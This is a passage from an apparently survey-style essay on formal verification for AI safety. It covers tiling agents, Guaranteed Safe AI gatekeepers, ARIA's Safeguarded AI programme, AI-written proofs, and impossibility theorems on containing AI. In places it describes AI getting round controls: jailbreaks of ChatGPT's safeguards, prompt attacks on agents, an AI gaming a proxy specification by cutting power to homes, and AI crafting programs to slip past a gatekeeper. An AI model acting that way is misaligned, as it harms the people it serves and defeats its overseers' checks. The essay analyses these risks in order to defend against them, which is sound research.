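*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is the most direct continuation of the work on successors. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A property "tiles" if this trust preserves it from one decision to the next, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

Ordinary decision theories often fail to tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory, which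 Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the response the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues first proved that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They found this unsatisfying because such an agent has already worked out everything it will ever do, whereas an agent that trusts a more capable successor must rely on decisions it can't predict.

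Their main theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only the rule that its later self will follow. This agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but the theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Success depends only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks.
- Each modification changes the agent's response in only one situation.
- The agent's separate decisions don't get in each other's way.
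- The agent never underestimates how good its later choice will be.

The third assumption excludes games like one that pays $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. An agent that is 80% sure its other self will press red expects $4 from red and only $2 from green, so it presses red and may miss the $10. It would do better to rewrite itself to coordinate with its other self.

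Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption especially strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent that can judge this about a much more capable successor has already solved much of the problem of trusting it. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no modification looks better to it by more than ε. For the agent to trust its later self fully, ε would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, for every possible modification at once.

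Logical induction might supply that kind of learning, and in *Seeking Collaborators* Demski mentions a limited tiling result based on it. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Also, at any given time, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite list of claims, and a claim that describes all those probabilities is longer than any claim on the list. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the belief states its policy is supposed to respond to. Demski and colleagues sketch extra conditions that might solve these problems, but they offer the resulting theorem only as a conjecture.

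*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system can't fully certify a successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. This avoids the Löbian obstacle but leaves open what happens after those steps.

Trust between an agent and its successor also isn't enough for safety, because an agent with bad goals could pass them on intact. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when a proxy replaces the real objective, a self-improving system's score on the real objective can fall even if the system never changes its goals. The paper compares its approach with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement.

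## Proving that a built system meets a safety specification

A Gödel machine checks its own changes. Developers could instead have a separate, much simpler program do the checking. The AI would propose an action together with a proof that the action is acceptably safe, and the program would check the proof before the AI could act. People could then use the AI without trusting it, provided that the proof covers the right property.

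### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Omohundro, turned this idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They start from the limits of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months, for example, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They hope for progress like that in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

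A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The **specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It can supply a proof or, like the Bayesian guardrail, a limit on the probability of harm.

Some guarantees need no world model. An engineer needs to examine only a controller to prove that it never orders a generator to exceed its rated power. But to prove that the controller never causes a blackout, the engineer also needs a model of the grid. That model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, and its designers should overestimate the dangers where they are unsure.

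The framework puts no conditions on the AI, which can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. This works because a proof is much easier to check than to find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. Users have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI. Researchers in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme used the name "gatekeeper" for the software that lets through only verified actions.

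Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives some of their examples.

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
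| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### A command to a power grid

Suppose an AI runs a town's electricity supply, which arrives over two lines that can each carry 100 megawatts (MW). The AI proposes to switch off one line for an hour so that a crew can repair it. The specification allows at most a 10-in-a-million chance of a blackout in any hour. The world model contains three statements about the next hour:

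- The remaining line fails with a probability of at most 4 in a million.
- Homes and businesses need more than 80 MW with a probability of at most 3 in a million.
- Electric cars draw anything from 0 to 20 MW.

The model gives no probabilities for the cars because it doesn't predict what their owners will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour in general this way. The guarantee then has to hold for every possibility in the range, as in infra-Bayesianism.

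The AI sends the gatekeeper its command and a short proof. A blackout happens only if the line fails or total demand exceeds 100 MW. The cars never draw more than 20 MW, so total demand can exceed 100 MW only if homes and businesses need more than 80 MW. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is 7 in a million. This is below the limit, so the gatekeeper passes the command on. During a heatwave, the chance that homes and businesses need more than 80 MW might be 1 in 1,000, in which case the AI can't produce a valid proof and both lines stay on.

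As with impact measures, doing nothing isn't always safe. The line that needs repair could be about to start a fire. So some designs add a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails a check, and engineers then have to verify the combined system.

As with a quantilizer, the hourly limits also add up, here to almost 9% over the 8,760 hours in a year. The world model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a year of hourly steps, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance that the model stays right if ε is 1 in 10,000, and a 99% chance if ε is 1 in a million. No proof can supply ε, because ε describes how the model relates to the real town.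 If people buy more electric cars and start to draw 30 MW, the town may lose power even though every step of the proof is still valid.

Adding up hourly limits gives weak guarantees over long periods, so researchers also look for certificates that cover all future time. One kind is a function that gives each state of the grid a danger score of 0 or more. Suppose the score is 1 at the start and at least 100,000 in every blackout state, and the controller never lets the score's expected value rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever having a blackout is then at most 1 in 100,000. If it were higher, blackouts alone would push the expected score above 1.

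An AI can search for such a function by training a second neural network. The checker then only has to confirm what happens in a single step, though it must do so for every state. In *Safeguarded AI*, the UK programme's revised thesis, Ammann thinks these neural certificates are promising because a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. If the controller is a neural network, however, checking the certificate still requires proving something about that network.

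### Proofs about neural networks

Suppose the office robot uses a tiny network to decide whether the floor is dry. From two sensor readings, a and b, the network calculates

score = max(a + b, 0) − max(a − b, 0),

and the robot treats the floor as dry if the score is positive. With readings of 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.6. If each reading could be off by up to 0.1, then a + b is at least 0.6 and a − b is at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.2. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no series of tests could do.

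If the readings could be off by 0.2, the same method gives a lower limit of −0.2, which doesn't prove that the score is positive. The limit is too low because the method combines the lowest value of a + b with the highest value of a − b, and these two values can't occur together. A verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If a is at least as large as b, the score is 2b, which is at least 0.2. If a is smaller than b, the score is a + b, which is at least 0.4, so the score is positive in both cases. But each unit of a network that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

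Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. One standard benchmark is a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, and entrants had to check whether small changes to an image's pixels could change its label. The largest open-weight language models are far larger, with around a trillion parameters.

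Many of these proofs concern robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer throughout a small region around a known input. This falls far short of safe conduct, since the robot's network would be robust even if it called a wet floor dry throughout the region. The proof covers only the regions that somebody chose to check, and most of what an agent meets in an open world lies outside them. Safety also depends on what happens after the answer, so an AI can be robust and still unsafe if it orders the same poisonous cleaning fluid however the request is worded.

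Weaker, statistical guarantees are available for larger models. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random produce no unsafe answer, the rate of unsafe answers to prompts drawn in the same way is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes frameworks that certify language models for secure code and against catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than ordinary benchmarks give. A statistical guarantee applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover prompts chosen by someone trying to make the model fail.

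A gatekeeper avoids the problem of size by checking the large model's output instead of the model itself. In Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems*, a superintelligent AI runs inside a sealed computing environment and may release only a plan or a much smaller controller, with a proof that this output meets the specification.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK research agency ARIA based a research programme on this approach, directed by David "davidad" Dalrymple. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, researchers would first show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. These demonstrations would then help build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

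ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the system. It funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals, but cancelled the second phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. Dalrymple had also come to think it more likely than not that no team would win the money, and ARIA's chief technology officer, on hearing this, suggested stopping immediately.

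Nora Ammann was programme director by May 2026, when ARIA published the revised thesis. She reports that the £18 million went to tools that large numbers of AI agents will use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. She also writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A newsletter about Guaranteed Safe AI had already turned towards security, as *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) announced.

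Formal verification has a good record in cybersecurity. An earlier American programme called HACMS used formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first project, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for signals that once travelled along dedicated wires. ARIA is inviting teams to build verified components in eight-week sprints, with a separate team of attackers testing each component.

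This is a sensible response to changed circumstances, but it is a retreat from the original route to existential safety. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI whose developers use one, and Conitzer's shutdown theorem also depended on developers' cooperation. Secure software would block some of the ways a badly aligned AI could cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't limit what such an AI could do with powers its owners had freely given it.

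### AI-written proofs

Dalrymple's forecast about AI's abilities was right. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, mostly without human help, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Mathematicians had been making an organised effort to do the same since 2024.

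The next month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) did the same for ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that no input of the permitted size causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

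Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proof for a single program took about 600,000 lines for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in the XML library libexpat. The practical benefits are large, whatever the proofs imply about AI safety.

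The guarantees cover only 239 specific ways into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library could misread every figure in a bank statement and still satisfy the specification, as long as it didn't crash. Claude also proved that the Linux version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format, which is a stronger guarantee. Engineers had written that standard long before, so Claude had a precise description of correct behaviour to work from.

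A verified program can also depend on software that has bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a different version of zlib, written and verified in Lean. According to jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), the program itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs. But the fuzzing found two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on.

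When proofs take this little effort, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a verification company, say the bottleneck is specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. In the cryptography work described in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human labour went into statements and definitions. People had to review these over dozens of rounds, since no program can check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Reviewing them for a complete cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean.

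*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* likewise states as a rule that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The gap between specification and world is small for a compression library, but it contains most of the problem for an AI that acts in society.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Suppose the power grid's specification defines a blackout as a loss of voltage at the town's main substation. The AI could cut off half the homes to save money while the substation stayed live, and its proof that it causes no blackouts would still be valid. The definition is only a proxy for what the town wants, and an AI that searches for cheap plans will find cases where the two differ. A better definition would mention the homes, but somebody would then have to decide whether a hospital counts for more than a house and whether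 a ten-second interruption counts at all.

A chatbot is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that it must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the person who receives it, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that have to be learned from observation. Designers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

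The critical essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares Guaranteed Safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces in a bridge. It points out that Guaranteed Safe AI goes far beyond those models, because it adds a formal specification of safety and its proponents hope to get very strong guarantees from it. This weakens the analogy with the bridges of the 1870s, because engineers made bridges safer with approximate models and wide margins, and had a fairly clear idea of what it means for a bridge to fall down.

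Defenders of the framework have several replies. One is that designers should specify much less. In Dalrymple's list, the specification covers only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work out the harder question of what they value. The list adds several restrictions to keep the AI from seeking power:

- The AI's plan runs for a limited time, after which the system shuts down.
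- The AI gets no extra credit for raising its chance of success above a cap such as 98%, because in an uncertain world more power would always raise it a little further.
- The AI loses credit for moving the world away from what would have happened without powerful AI.
- The world model leaves human decisions largely open, so that the AI gains nothing by controlling people to keep its predictions accurate.

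A commenter objected that some catastrophes are as hard to define as human values. For example, an AI might flood the world with persuasive messages until everyone was effectively insane. To rule this out, the specification would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Dalrymple replied that the AI in the sealed environment is never allowed to argue about values, only to claim that its plan meets the specification. The search also can't find plans that work through propaganda, because the world model doesn't predict how people respond to language.

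That prevents the AI from planning to manipulate people, but its plans could still manipulate them by accident. A proof that holds however people behave also holds if they go mad, and their madness counts as harm only if the specification defines it as harm. The commenter also asked how to measure departures from the world's normal course when every action has butterfly effects. Impact measures face the same difficulty. One participant tried to answer but conceded that the reply didn't address the question directly.

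Others doubt that a computer could check a model of the world this large. Dalrymple answered that a verifier can always produce a correct bound in a finite time, though the bound may be too loose to justify releasing the plan. The project would then be "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" means a runaway increase in AI's power. This is the right way to fail for safety, but operators would have a strong commercial reason to switch off a gatekeeper that refuses nearly everything.

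Modelling human behaviour raises a similar problem. In the town's world model, the cars can draw up to 20 MW. If they could draw any amount, the AI could never prove that any action was safe, even leaving both lines on. The range therefore has to be wide enough to include what the cars might actually draw, but narrow enough to allow a proof. Engineers can set that range for electric cars by counting the chargers, but they have no comparable way to limit what eight billion people might do in response to a new technology.

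Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This isn't fully convincing, because to do harm the AI only needs a model that is accurate about one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be accurate about every plan the AI might submit.

Defenders' best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that people can inspect and criticise them. They add that anyone can check a proof, so nobody has to take an expert's word for it. AI could also help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate definitions of harm give different results. But people would still have to decide which definition was right in each case.

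A reply in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to prove things about existing ones. This also answers a common objection from undecidability, since engineers wouldn't need a method that works for every possible program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted place or time. Specifying these devices wouldn't require a general definition of harm. But someone would have to list the pathogens, and the guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous one that nobody had thought of.

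### Combining guarantees

Proving that each component of a system works alone does little to show that the components will work together. Suppose a town's electricity supply is 10 MW short. A battery controller measures the gap every minute and corrects 120% of it. On its own, it turns the shortage of 10 into a surplus of 2, then a shortage of 0.4, and soon the gap is negligible. An engineer can prove that this rule always shrinks the gap, and the same proof applies to a generator controller that follows the same rule. But if the town installs both, they correct 240% of the gap each minute. The shortage of 10 becomes a surplus of 14, then a shortage of 19.6, then a surplus of 27.4, and the swings keep growing until something breaks. Both proofs are valid, but each assumes that nothing else is correcting the gap.

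The usual remedy is to give each component a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. If each of the two controllers has a contract guaranteeing that it corrects exactly 90% of the gap, the combined correction is 180%, and the gap shrinks by a fifth every minute. An engineer can prove this from the contracts without examining how either controller works. Adding a third controller with the same contract raises the correction to 270%, and the gap grows again. The contracts therefore have to account for every component that will ever join the system, which is difficult when companies keep connecting new AI agents to the same networks.

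Dalrymple and colleagues regard this kind of reasoning as essential for large systems, but many AI components have no specification that a contract could use. For example, nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car's vision system to recognise a pedestrian. They recommend writing a specification for the whole car, requiring that it not hit anyone, and having software infer contracts for the parts. A car can also combine several sensors. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Two copies of the same neural network would tend to miss the same pedestrians, so the second would add almost nothing.

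Contracts are also needed between software and the hardware that runs it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical behaviour of the hardware that violated the proofs' assumptions. One proposal is to verify every layer, starting from simple tamper-proof chips and sensors. Ammann raises a further problem for organisations that rely on each other's proofs. The recipient of a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the version of the system they are using.

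The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has made composition one of its main subjects. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They plan to develop mechanisms with provable guarantees and study whether the guarantees still hold when the mechanisms become part of larger systems of models, tools, people and institutions. They also expect to prove that some combinations are impossible. The institute has not yet chosen topics for its working groups.

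RESI's model is modern cryptography, which replaced a cycle of breaking and patching codes with precise definitions of security. Cryptographers also have long experience with composition. Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and researchers later found that some of these protocols can leak secrets when several copies run at once. They responded with stronger definitions that account for other protocols running at the same time. But cryptographers could say exactly what an attacker must not learn and could leave human judgement out of the definition.

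RESI calls for including it. An engineer can read a controller's code and confirm that it corrects 90% of the gap, but the operator who has to act on an alarm at 3 a.m. and the company that has to decide whether to keep paying for the gatekeeper have no code to read.

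## Impossibility theorems and what they rule out

RESI's founders expect to prove that some combinations of guarantees are impossible. Other researchers go much further and claim that nobody can ever prove a general AI system safe. Most of these claims build on a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936. Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about how far it applies to the systems people choose to build.

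### No checker works for every program

A program halts if it eventually finishes running. Turing proved that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

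No procedure can decide for every program whether it does harm, either. Suppose the office robot runs some program T, sealed off from the outside world, and then floods the office, so that the flood happens if and only if T halts. A procedure that could always detect harm could then decide whether any given T halts, which is impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (preprint 2016, journal article 2021). They concluded that no algorithm can contain a superintelligent machine, meaning that none can stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

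In 1953, Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, including whether it is harmful, is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Behaviour means the outputs a program gives for its inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being less than 100 lines long, which are often easy to check.

### Designers can choose what to build

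*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is about arbitrary programs. It shows that no procedure can judge every program, but people can still judge particular ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. A program that opened the safe on finding a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would have been just as hard to judge until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. Anyone can now cite his proof to show that the program is harmless. Designers of an office robot have no reason to install either program.

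Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because Claude's proofs about open-source libraries concern ordinary software written in such languages. Even if the robot can run any computation, its designers can rule out the flood, whatever T does, if nothing connects the robot to a tap. The point about the state of the world is stronger, but it concerns the difficulty of modelling the world and defining harm, which Turing's theorem doesn't address.

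Melo and colleagues turned the reply into a design principle in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They proposed building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and requiring every system to halt. Infinitely many such systems exist. But halting doesn't make a system safe, because the robot can flood the office and then halt. The combination also needs proofs, as well as the parts, because parts that work well alone can fail together, as the battery and generator controllers did.

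Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting machines don't escape undecidability. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety statement, whether it holds in all possible finite systems. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite system. A company that deploys one system on known hardware needs an answer only for that system, so an exhaustive search would be enough if it were feasible.

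Nayebi found a similar limit for agents that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever stop being corrigible, but a randomised algorithm can check in a reasonable time whether an agent stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps. If the check runs the agent many times, it can miss rare disasters, as any test on a sample can.

### What a gatekeeper has to give up

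Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI submits and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must support every decision with evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The table shows, for each of three rules, whether such evidence can exist for every permitted program and for every forbidden one.

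| Rule | For every violation | For every compliant program |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of the robot opening the safe proves a violation, but a year of leaving it closed doesn't prove that the robot will never open it. For the third rule, neither a long wait nor a thousand quick answers shows whether the rule holds.

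Any reliable rulebook for the first rule fails to certify some safe program about the same size as the rulebook. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program, which searches for valid evidence of its own safety, opens the safe if it finds any, and otherwise does nothing. A reliable rulebook can't certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe but uncertified. Rejecting it does no harm, since nobody has a use for it.

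The gatekeeper's practical value depends on how many useful programs it rejects. Pérez-Acle proves that it can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Linux already has such a gatekeeper, eBPF, which admits only those extensions to the system's core that it can prove safe. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the crudest possible list, which includes only systems that don't contain the forbidden action, covered 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods would admit more, but the decline suggests that simple restrictions reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow.

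Pérez-Acle says that gatekeeping isn't hopeless. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has similar theorems but a much stronger title. It defines a set of dangerous programs by what they do, and proves that no guardrail can block all of them without also blocking some harmless ones. It also proves that no finite blacklist can include every dangerous program. Neither result shows that safety is unverifiable, because a guardrail can block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, for example by allowing only a finite list of approved programs.

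### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's most ambitious claim is about programs that modify themselves through an update rule, which turns each program into its next version. Safety is again any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The theorem covers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and never turn a program with no output into a safe one. For any such rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for "narrow" AI, whose behaviour has stopped changing.

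This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the office robot learns a new cleaning route every night, but the update rule gives every new version the same module, which limits the motors to walking pace. The robot's behaviour keeps changing, yet anyone who reads the update rule can prove that every new version will obey the speed limit. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule never turns a program that obeys the limit into one that breaks it. The theorem also assumes that an update rule always turns two programs that behave the same way into programs that also behave the same way. A Gödel machine may not satisfy this assumption, because it changes its code only after finding a proof, and it may find a proof for one program but not for another with the same behaviour.

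Gumbau Mezquita mentions restricted update rules but treats them as sacrificing some capacity for self-improvement. Nobody knows how much capacity a very capable system would lose, and the theorem doesn't measure it.

The paper also argues that AI systems can't solve the problem by supervising one another, because a supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and so would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. But a proof checker of a few hundred lines can check a proof from a far more capable system. The paper's argument against weak supervisors covers only those that watch a system's outputs on a limited set of inputs, whereas a proof checker checks a proof, which can cover infinitely many inputs. The short calculation about the robot's floor sensor covered infinitely many readings because it used the network's formula.

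### Proofs about something other than safety

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned if it blocks every prompt that its operator's policy forbids and answers the rest. The paper claims to cover every AI system that contains information worth protecting, whatever its design. Its main theorem states that for any checker, there is a truth related to the forbidden prompts that the checker can't confirm. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any policy.

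The unprovable truth in the proof has the form "every program that prints x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. Gregory Chaitin used such statements in the 1970s to derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a checker could confirm one for a large n, a short program could search for the confirmation and print x, which would make the statement false. The argument is about program length, but a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids x. If the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", a one-line filter enforces it perfectly, even though Chaitin's theorem still holds.

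Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a list too long to build in practice could in principle classify them all correctly. Vassilev offers a separate proof for this situation, but in one of its two cases the statement that the checker can't confirm is false, so not confirming it is the correct result.

NIST, the American standards agency where Vassilev works, announced the published article in June 2026. It said that no AI system's rules can withstand every possible prompt, and recommended that operators constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly. This is good advice, but the support for it comes from experience with attacks, not from the theorem. People have hidden forbidden requests in poems, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters, and Vassilev cites recent tests in which prompt-based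 attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. A policy about harmful intent is much harder to enforce than one about the word "bomb" because language is ambiguous, but the theorem doesn't depend on that ambiguity.

Two papers by Jasper Yao claim that safe and useful AI is mathematically impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) calls a policy perfectly safe if it does no harm on any input, and considers networks flexible enough to fit any pattern on a finite set of inputs. One of its five arguments is that the safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible settings, so training will almost certainly miss them. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change of settings can make any safe network unsafe, which is true only at the edge of the safe region. Yao's own experiment contradicts the result. Of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind, 186 (0.372%) were below the paper's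 danger threshold, but random sampling would almost surely have found none if the safe set had zero volume.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) concludes that every useful network that can approximate any continuous function must fail catastrophically, where a catastrophe is an abrupt change in behaviour after a small change in the input. This definition includes the points where a single unit of the network switches on, and it would also include a thermostat turning on the heating. In one example, the paper calculates a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003. Complexity here is roughly the number of neurons, so a network with one neuron is already too complex.

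Yao also cites adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones but cause a network to make serious mistakes. These are good evidence that today's networks are brittle, but they don't show that every useful network has to be.

### Checks that are possible but too slow

A real computer has finite memory, so a program that receives no new input must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Every question about its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle. This is little help in practice, because even 34 bytes of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

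Suppose a controller reads m yes-or-no sensors and counts as perfectly safe only if no combination of readings leads to harm. One harmful combination proves the controller unsafe, and anyone can check that example quickly. The obvious way to prove it safe is to try all 2ᵐ combinations, which is about a million for 20 sensors and 10³⁰ for 100. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao proves that checking perfect safety in this sense is coNP-complete. A method that was fast for every controller would therefore imply that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think that is false.

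If programs may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can check every program by running it for T steps in isolation. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and, if it gets an answer in time, does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for eight gatekeepers at eight time limits. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, and the other seven were wrong at every limit.

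Such cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidental harm, but less so about an AI that designs programs to get past a gatekeeper.

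Yao argues that worst cases matter for advanced AI because a capable system with bad goals will look for them. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the complexity theorem is about the worst case among systems, and designers can choose a system that is easy to check. A gatekeeper can also reject any program it can't verify quickly, however cleverly an AI has written it. Gumbau Mezquita's "trilemma", that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast in every case, allows this because the gatekeeper gives up completeness. Developers then have to find out whether it still accepts any useful programs.

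### Debate with a weak judge

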